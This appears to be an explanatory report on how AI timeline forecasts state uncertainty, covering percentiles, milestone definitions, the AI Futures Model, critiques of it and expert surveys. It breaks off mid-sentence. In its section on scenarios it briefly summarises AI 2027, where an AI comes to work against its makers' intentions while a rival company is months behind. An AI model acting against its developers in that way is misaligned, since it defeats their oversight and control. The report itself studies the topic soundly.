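# Uncertainty ranges in AI timeline forecasts and the choice of which scenarios to publish

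## What a timeline forecast states and what a scenario adds

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as automating programming or AI research. A scenario is a dated story of one possible future, in which earlier events cause later ones. Both attach dates to events, and people easily confuse them. But a forecaster who publishes a timeline spreads probability over many years, often decades, while a scenario writer has to pick one date.

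A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution that gives the chance the milestone will have arrived by each date. Much of the field's vocabulary is for summarizing this distribution in one or two numbers.

### Reading a forecast

Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress and writes scenarios about it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, he described his forecast for an automated coder, roughly an AI that can take over all of a company's programming. Speaking from memory, he gave it a 20% chance of arriving by about the end of 2027 (his 20th percentile), a 50% chance by about 2032 (his median) and a 75% chance by the late 2030s or perhaps 2040 (his 75th percentile). The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

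The numbers are useful only for practice because they are out of date. AXRP published the episode in August 2026, but Filan and Lifland had recorded it months earlier, soon after Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland had moved his median to mid-2030 by April, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). This was part of a wider shift, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) attributes mainly to one report by the evaluation group METR.

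An uncertainty interval is a pair of percentiles with the probability that lies between them. Lifland's 20th and 75th percentiles are about twelve years apart and enclose 55% of his probability. A few months before the interview, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he had put the 10th percentile in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. That 10th-to-90th interval encloses 80% of the probability and spans more than 57 years. His view seems to have hardly changed between the two forecasts, so a reader learns very little from a range quoted without its percentages.

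The December figures are also lopsided, with five years between the 10th percentile and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90th. Forecasters call this thin spread of probability over late dates a long tail. Lifland's reason for it is that computing power and research staff have grown at rates nobody can sustain far into the 2030s. If automation has not arrived by then, progress towards it slows, which spreads the remaining probability over many later years.

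When a forecast has a long tail, its common summary numbers differ. The median is the date that the event is equally likely to fall before or after, and the mode is the single most likely year. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any year in which it has not happened yet, its most likely year is the first, because each later year also requires that the event did not happen earlier. Its median falls in the seventh year, its average waiting time is ten years, and its 90th percentile falls in the twenty-second year. All four numbers summarize the same forecast, so a forecaster can truthfully say that next year is the most likely year and that the event will probably not happen next year.

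Lifland's own figures show the same gap. In the interview he put his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2035, while his most likely year was still about 2028 or 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines the two statistics separately. Anyone comparing an old forecast with a new one has to check that both use the same statistic.

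The width of the distribution can matter more than any of these summaries. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave most people with broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but he told Rob Wiblin that he cannot rule out its arrival within nine months, which the median alone does not show.

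### Which milestone

A timeline forecast also needs to specify the event its date refers to. The AI Futures Project uses an ordered series of milestones, and surveys of experts add one beyond the highest of these.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
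| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | The AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks: its lead over them is twice their lead over the median professional |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people |

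The lower milestones concern one industry and are defined by what a company would choose if it had to. TED-AI and ASI cover cognitive work in general. Full automation of labour also covers jobs such as nursing and roofing, and it adds the demanding condition that machines be cheaper than human workers.

"AGI" can refer to several of these milestones. The AI Futures Project uses it for TED-AI, but other people mean something less or more capable, so two forecasters who give different dates for "AGI" may disagree only about which milestone the word means. A single forecaster's dates also vary by milestone. In the interview, Lifland's medians were about 2032 for AC, 2035 for TED-AI and 2036 for ASI, and a journalist could have reported any of the three as his date for AGI. The spread is far larger among academics. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a 2023 survey in which the median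 was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says one of the main errors is that people use the same words to forecast very different things. His own 2038 forecast, for example, is for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. This matches none of the milestones above, so it would be a mistake to subtract Lifland's 2035 from his 2038 and report a three-year disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, adds dates that have no fixed place in the sequence of milestones, such as the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A government could reasonably want to know several of these dates, and a forecast of AC gives none of them directly.

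None of the milestones can be measured directly today, so forecasters look for a current measurement that leads up to them. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Lifland's group has used the trend in time horizons to estimate when AC will arrive. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter stretches of actual research. If he is right, extrapolating the time horizon gives too early a date for the milestone.

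### When it starts and how fast it goes

AC and SAR get so much attention because they could be followed by recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Takeoff is the period of progress after AI has automated coding or AI research. Forecasters estimate its speed separately from its start date.

The two are separate because a self-improvement loop can start without leading to an intelligence explosion. Economists and others who doubt an explosion point to diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of RSI and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, better AI researchers would spend their extra ability on harder problems. Even the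 AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, produces some runs in which takeoff lasts months and others in which it stalls until more computing power arrives. At the time of the interview, Lifland's median estimate for the time from AC to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was ten years or a bit more.

Subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong speed. Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. He attributed the mismatch to adding two long-tailed distributions. For example, suppose a project has two independent stages, and each takes one year with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%. The median for each stage is one year, but the chance that both go quickly is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is eleven years.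 Subtracting the first stage's median from that would wrongly suggest a median of ten years for the second stage.

Mowshowitz points out that RSI does not begin at a single moment, although he finds it useful to speak of a point when it is clearly under way and people are less and less involved. Forecasting the date of a defined milestone, such as SAR, avoids some of this vagueness.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

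Many timeline forecasts estimate when something will happen only under a stated assumption. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, for example, expected SAR at some point in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their probabilities apply only if that assumption holds, and the forecast doesn't estimate how likely it is to hold.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project explicitly adopted the practice of having all its forecasters predict what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the project's supplementary materials had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, while some forecasters were assuming there would be none. The forecasters consider the new approach more informative than also guessing at the odds of various slowdowns. It probably is more informative for a government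 deciding whether to intervene, which needs to know what happens if it does nothing.

Assuming that no slowdown will happen usually makes a forecast's range narrower. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by 2035 if there is no slowdown, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut those figures to 5% and 40%. Combining the two cases gives 8.5% by the end of 2027 and 75% by 2035. The early end of the range barely moves, but 2035 is now the 75th percentile instead of the 90th, and the new 90th percentile is later. A reader who mistakes the conditional range for an unconditional one will expect the milestone too early and with too much confidence.

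In the post containing the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development. If the companies took that advice, the forecast would not be tested.

### What a story adds and what it leaves out

A scenario gives reasons why one year should differ from another and describes what people do in the meantime, which a distribution over dates does not. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), AI systems come close to automating coding in early 2027, so China steals the leading American company's model and shrinks the American lead. Later that year, signs appear that the company's AI is working against its makers' intentions, and the committee that must decide whether to slow down knows that a rival is only months behind. Readers may doubt any of these steps, but together they show how a failure of computer security could affect a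 political decision.

The scenario leaves out the rest of the probability distribution. By early 2026, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which left about 80% of his probability on futures slower than the one in the scenario.

Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely to be entirely right. A scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting them all right. Lifland said the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail, and he granted that many of the details were individually unlikely. He recalled giving something like 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI systems acquire in the story. Choosing the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem, because it makes the story too calm. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each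 month of something wild. The best guess for any given month is that nothing wild happens, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is about two in three. He thought *AI 2027* had probably erred in that direction.

A scenario also has to specify what people decide, which a conditional forecast can hold fixed. Two scenarios may differ because the technology advances faster in one of them, or because a government or company acts differently. Readers can't tell which from the dates alone, since SAR could arrive in 2032 because the research was hard or because somebody stopped it for four years. The same is true of branches, the alternative continuations that a writer gives a scenario from a common point.

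What counts as a mistake in a scenario depends on the writer's purpose. *AI 2027* is a predictive scenario, which describes what its authors expected to happen. The AI Futures Project said that its goal was predictive accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation, so it is fair to judge the story against what actually happens. An exploratory scenario shows what could happen, whether or not anyone thinks it likely. The project's own comparison was with the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Officers can do this without expecting a war, and the exercise fails only if the course of events they study could not occur or they would learn nothing from it.

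A prescriptive scenario shows what its authors recommend. The same group's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is at least partly of this kind. Lifland said in the interview, while his team was still working on it, that it would show the US government acting as the authors hoped it would. Filan suggested that such a story is wishful about governments but a forecast about technical progress, and Lifland agreed. A reader therefore has to judge the two parts differently. The recommendation may still be sound even if no government follows it, but the plan may not work for a government that does follow it if the technical forecasts are badly off.

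## How a model turns uncertain inputs into a range of dates

The AI Futures Project released the simulation behind its forecasts, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. When the forecasters are unsure of a quantity, such as how fast time horizons are growing, they can enter a range of values instead of a single number. Using a method called Monte Carlo simulation, the program draws one value from each range, calculates when each milestone would arrive if those values were right, and repeats this many times with new draws. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does.

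Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counts 33 parameters in the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that data support only some of their values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model therefore mostly combines judgements, some of which affect the forecast far more than others.

### A forecast worked by hand

The first step of the December 2025 version is simple enough to do on paper. The forecasters take METR's record of time horizons at an 80% success rate, decide how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, and extend the trend until it reaches that length.

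Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI today has an 80% horizon of 3 hours, and an automated coder needs one of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 667, or about 9.4 doublings. That takes 38 months at 4 months per doubling and 66 months at 7 months per doubling.

Both answers assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes T0 months and each later one takes a fraction d less time than the last, then n doublings take

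T0 × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

months. With a first doubling of 4 months and d = 0.1, so that each doubling takes 10% less time, the 9.4 doublings take about 25 months. If each takes 10% more time instead, d is −0.1 and the total is about 58 months. The effect is lopsided: speeding up by 10% each time takes about a year off the original 38 months, while slowing down by 10% adds 20 months. A forecaster whose doubts about d are perfectly symmetrical will still get a range of dates that stretches further on the late side.

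The forecasters also disagree about the requirement. Eli Lifland's median was about 125 years of human work. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 3 years until April 2026, when he cut it to 1 year. The AI Futures Project explained that he did so because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table extends the illustration to both ends of that disagreement.

| First doubling | Required horizon | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if all take the same time | Months if each takes 10% more time |
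|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 work-year | 25 | 38 | 58 |
| 4 months | 125 work-years | 33 | 65 | 150 |
| 7 months | 1 work-year | 44 | 66 | 101 |
| 7 months | 125 work-years | 57 | 114 | 262 |

Lengthening the first doubling from 4 to 7 months multiplies every figure by 1.75. Moving across a row, from doublings that speed up to doublings that slow down, multiplies the wait by 2.3 for the one-year requirement and by 4.6 for the 125-year one. The growth parameter d also determines how much the requirement matters. With a first doubling of 4 months, raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 adds only 8 months if doublings speed up, but more than seven years if they slow down. Lifland and Kokotajlo could therefore differ on the requirement by a factor of 125 and still forecast similar dates, as long as both expected the trend to accelerate.

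The same parameter dominates the real model. Kokotajlo reported that when he replaced his accelerating trend with constant doublings and changed nothing else, his forecast for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Kwa found a much larger effect in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that nobody can estimate it precisely, because the time horizon itself is poorly defined for very long tasks. For example, it is unclear how much feedback a manager would give an AI with a three-year horizon during its three-year project.

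### Why the trend might accelerate

Past data can't settle the value of d. A physicist who writes as titotal showed this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by fitting two curves to the only 11 METR measurements available at the time. Both curves had three adjustable parameters, grew faster than an exponential, and fitted the data about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

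So the forecasters rely on conceptual arguments, which Lifland set out in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). A superintelligent AI would presumably be better than people at coding tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so the trend must accelerate at some point. Lifland also argues that long tasks depend heavily on planning, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from a one-year project to a two-year project more easily than specialized knowledge carries over from one short task to another.

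titotal doubts both arguments. A task that takes a person infinitely long is hard to make sense of, and current language models learn from examples, which are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. Lifland's answer on infinity is that the AI needn't do anything infinitely difficult. It only has to do whatever a person can do, however long the person would take.

Even if he is right, it follows only that the trend must bend before superintelligence. The trend could stay straight until well after AI has automated coding, in which case d would be close to zero throughout the forecast period. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration starts at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He concedes that the model's formula probably accelerates too much at shorter horizons, but he found no comparably simple formula that fitted his intuitions better. His median for the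 December model makes each doubling 8% easier than the last.

### From months to effective compute

In the model, progress comes from increases in effective compute, whereas the worked example attributes it to the passage of time. Effective compute is the amount of computing power it would take to train an equally capable AI using today's methods. It rises when a company uses more chips or when its researchers find more efficient ways to train. If training compute and software efficiency both double, effective compute goes up fourfold.

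To convert the required time horizon into effective compute, the program simulates progress without any help from AI and matches each date on METR's chart to a level of effective compute. It then extends the relationship between horizon and effective compute until the horizon reaches the requirement, which gives the effective compute that an automated coder would need. The model uses time horizons only for this step. When a company reaches that level of effective compute depends on how quickly chips, staff and software improve.

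AI assistance speeds up the software part. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set this curve using the level of effective compute at which AI can do all the coding and their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. More automated coding lets a company run more experiments. How much it learns from each one depends on research taste, the model's term for skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. The experiments improve the software, which raises effective compute and so automates more coding.

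Several factors limit this feedback loop. Coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another in the model, so work that AI can't yet do holds up the rest. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, and a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only about ten times as much. Experiments also need computing power, which AI coders don't supply, and ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Nobody knows how strong these limits are. Kwa quotes a 90% interval from the project of 2 to 201 times the present speed for research with unlimited coding labour.

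Such a wide input doesn't always make the output wide, because most runs combine some fast values with some slow ones, and these partly cancel. They cancel less when the values tend to be fast or slow together. The forecasters think some do, so they link the draws for how quickly AI improves at coding to the draws for how quickly it improves at research taste. The link makes extreme runs more common and has an even larger effect on the speed of progress after automation.

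### Why late dates spread out

The model assumes a path over time for computing power and for research staff. The project expects both to grow more slowly in the 2030s as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. Kwa uses similar figures in his own model. He assumes that research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. He also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, with growth then falling gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058.

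Consider two runs that differ only in how much computing power an automated coder needs, with one requiring ten times as much as the other. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a company takes about 2.4 years to increase its computing power tenfold, so the two dates are about 2.4 years apart if both runs finish before 2029. At 1.25-fold growth, the same increase takes more than ten years. Better software would shorten the wait in both cases, but the people and experiments that improve software also grow more slowly in the later period. The same tenfold difference therefore separates the dates by a couple of years in the 2020s and by about a decade in the 2050s, which stretches the late tail of the range.

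The late tail therefore depends on a forecast of investment. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, noted that the paths for compute and staff dated from December 2025 and that his expectations for AI spending had risen since. If companies can keep up their present growth for a few more years, many of the slower runs will finish sooner.

The model is also least reliable at these dates. Its makers follow a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series starts in 2019, so by that rule forecasters in late 2025 could trust the trend until the early 2030s. The makers still run the simulation into the 2050s and beyond, and they acknowledge that it becomes more likely to diverge from reality with every year.

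### The forecaster's correction

The forecasters then adjust the output by hand, because they don't believe the simulation contains everything that matters. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He published mid-2032 and 2085 instead, to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and the possibility that companies run short of useful training data. He had moved his forecast later than an earlier model's output for the same reason, and he felt that events had justified this.

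The correction moved his median by about a year and a half and his 90th percentile by 23 years. Much of the width of his published range therefore came from his judgement about the simulation rather than the simulation itself.

Kokotajlo's gut feeling was that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model, which gave a median of 2029 with his inputs, but he added a year to that median out of caution. He also widened the distribution at both ends, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Halstead made a similar correction in August 2026. The model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

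Forecasters sometimes adjust a model's dates to be earlier. The AI Futures Project explained in January 2026 that Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI was 1.5 years earlier than the model's. The model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy, and he thought both would speed up progress after coding was automated.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the project had found two more ways to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters track the amount above 1 and assume that it roughly doubles at regular intervals.

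Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months. Starting in August 2026, it would reach 19 in the spring of 2028. The full model is more complicated, but the project says this calculation gives similar results.

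The evidence for the present uplift is poor. A METR experiment found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's own employees reported an average of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, but they may well have overstated it. METR's *Notes* summarizes a July 2026 argument by Kwa for a value between these. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa inferred from this, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents more than doubled individual researchers' output.

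At the extreme values for present uplift, Kokotajlo's calculation gives an automated coder in about 13 months (for an uplift of 4) or about 45 months (for an uplift of 1.04). That gap of under three years is small compared with the 21 years that Kwa got from the growth parameter. But the calculation assumes a constant doubling time, an assumption that caused major problems with time horizons. The project expects uplift to accelerate somewhat, though it considers that acceleration much less important than it is for time horizons.

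The other addition is revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points AI has gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

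Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the program mixes the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself and they share the rest of the simulation, including the assumed growth in computing power. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

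### A model with eight parameters

Kwa had moved away from time horizons six months earlier. His February 2026 model, which he built and wrote up in about 15 hours, has eight parameters and leaves out both time horizons and research taste. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all research tasks, the same staff can put twice as much effort into each remaining one. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

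The second equation calculates automation from capability. C × S is effective compute, E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The parameter v sets how steeply the curve rises.

Kwa based the ranges on what he calls educated guesses. He assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He was much less sure about v. At one end of his range, software has to become about 4.5 times as efficient to raise automation from 50% to 73%, and at the other end it has to become about 67 times as efficient.

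His median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032 (he gives it as both mid-2032 and late 2032), and most of the runs he plots reach that level by the early to mid-2030s. High values of β and low values of v delay it most. Either can push the date back a little, but it takes both to push it past 2036. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

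The conclusion of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is too strong. In the comments on the forum copy, a contributor to the AI Futures Model called the result implausibly confident about the years before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than his model. Another commenter removed software progress, so that AI research achieved nothing, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045. Because more computing power always means more automation in these equations, and computing power never stops growing, no draw of the parameters can leave AI stuck at, say, 80% of research tasks.

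Kwa has a reasonable argument against very late dates. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and nearly 40% a year later, automation is rising steeply, and at that rate it would be almost complete before about 2045. The commenter from the AI Futures Project pointed out that these percentages are guesses too. Both sides thought better measurements of uplift could settle much of the disagreement.

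### titotal's critique and the reply

The AI Futures Model replaced a simpler model the project had published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The older model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Its simpler version started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In just under half its runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

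titotal objected to the curve that this produces. In the formula above, even an infinite number of doublings takes only T0/d months, which is 45 months for these values. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. Despite its importance, the 10% figure had no range in the original model.

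The reply was that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also assume that the first doubling takes longer, because how hard a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but the 45 months are no better founded, since they still come from dividing one estimate by another.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the model's own forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The project traced this to a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder. Halfway there, research was going about three times as fast as it would without AI, when Lifland had intended a little under twice. Fixing the error alone moved the median nine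 months later.

After the error was fixed, the accelerating curve matched past time horizons much better, but the constant-doubling curve matched the earliest points worse. The project admits in its reply that the better match was partly luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication. The newsletter post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* suggests that much of the dispute is about how closely a forecasting model has to match past data. titotal expects a close match, as a physicist would. The forecasters answer that the early data points are few and noisy, and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone.

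They did accept several other points. They apologized because a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast hadn't come from the model. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the problems the two had found, along with some smaller ones, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They didn't change their position on acceleration, and Lifland now thinks the original model should have given it more weight.

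### Doubt about the model itself

titotal's broadest complaint was that even the wide ranges published with *AI 2027* were far too narrow. To show why, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story and some claim to fit METR's data. They included a steady exponential, a faster exponential that began in 2024, and a curve that levels off once AI companies have used up the easy gains. The six put a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and the forecasters wrote that the exercise would have been at home on their own blog.

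The forecast is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the right numbers to put into a given set of equations, such as whether time horizons double every 4 months or every 7. Random draws represent this well if the ranges reflect how unsure the forecaster is. Model uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves, which may have the wrong form, leave out something important or contain a programming error. More draws don't capture this, because every draw uses the same equations. Adding a parameter can turn some model uncertainty into parameter uncertainty, as Lifland did when he gave the 10% figure a range, but only for a flaw that somebody has already thought of.

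The project's revisions show how large model uncertainty can be. With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating trend, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. Updated estimates of the inputs account for about one year of the roughly five-year difference. About two years come from giving AI assistance a smaller effect before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find. Another year comes from counting the computing power that experiments need, and the last from slower growth in computing power and staff. The new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date. Its makers say these changes to the model shifted their views more than the new evidence about AI did.

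titotal's advice is to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about how AI develops. Lifland agrees but doesn't think that this lets anyone avoid putting numbers on it. He gives the example of somebody deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal at the start and pays off over a career. Being extremely uncertain could mean spreading the arrival of AGI evenly over the next thousand years, in which case the student should ignore it. It could also mean giving some weight to the AI company staff who expect it within a few years, and then the student has to ask how likely it is to arrive before graduation.

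## How ranges are collected from experts and forecasting platforms

The AI Futures Project's ranges come from a few forecasters who have spent months on one model. Most other published ranges combine the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people, few of whom have built a forecasting model. These ranges depend on what those people believe, how the questions are worded and how the answers are combined.

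### From three answers to a curve

Since 2016, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three dates paired with probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50.

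*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes how Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combined these answers in the 2023 survey. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, and then averaged the curves. The combined probability for 2040, for example, is the mean of the individual curves' probabilities for that year. The survey's headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

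The curves are gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the worst fits matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors badly distort one person's range but have little effect on the average of many. The combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points.

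The surveys also ask about full automation of labour, the milestone that covers every occupation. The dates for even odds have been:

| Survey taken in | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts collected the survey answers in the last row in December 2024 but published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The respondents therefore answered before seeing any of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

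The respondents are also not a cross-section of the field. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. Its researchers think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. If those people expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are too late. Grace notes another bias in the same direction in *FAQ*. In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. She thinks the forecasts are worth having because policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, but recommends treating them as rough estimates.

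### Asking for a year or for a probability

Surveys can ask people for either a date or a probability, with the other one given. AI Impacts does both. It gives half its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks how many years it will take for a milestone to become that likely. It gives the other half the years and asks how likely the milestone is by then. Respondents are assigned to the two versions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views.

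In the 2023 survey, the group asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the group asked for probabilities put that point 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found later timelines when they asked for probabilities.

The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, show that the wording of the question changes both the middle and the width of the range. People asked to name years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. People asked to name probabilities gave median answers of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

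AI Impacts averages the two groups to get its headline figure of 24 years, or 2047. This is reasonable, since nobody has shown that one version gets closer to people's real beliefs, but some of the width of the combined range comes from the questionnaire. The first version alone would have given a date around 2040, and the second a date around 2057.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger and harder to explain. Respondents have always put full automation more than half a century after HLMI. But a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job, so full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI, if not before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, gave a 50% chance of HLMI within about 45 years and of full automation within 122 years.

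Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about full automation, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than somebody thinking about "every task" in the abstract. If that is the explanation, the surveys contain two forecasts of nearly the same event, and it isn't obvious which one respondents would stand by after seeing both.

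Adamczewski found that others had reported the HLMI result, which gives the earlier date, far more widely than the result for full automation, although AI Impacts gives the two equal prominence. He proposes merging them, and his merged forecast for 2023 gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. Merging stops people from choosing whichever date suits them, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the merged date is not a forecast of either.

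### Doubt and disagreement in the same range

An average of experts' forecasts can look very uncertain even when each expert is certain. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and another is sure that it will arrive in 2060. The average of their forecasts gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, stays at 50% until 2060 and then rises to 100%. Its 10th percentile is 2028 and its 90th is 2060.

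For an average of this kind, the total spread splits exactly into two parts:

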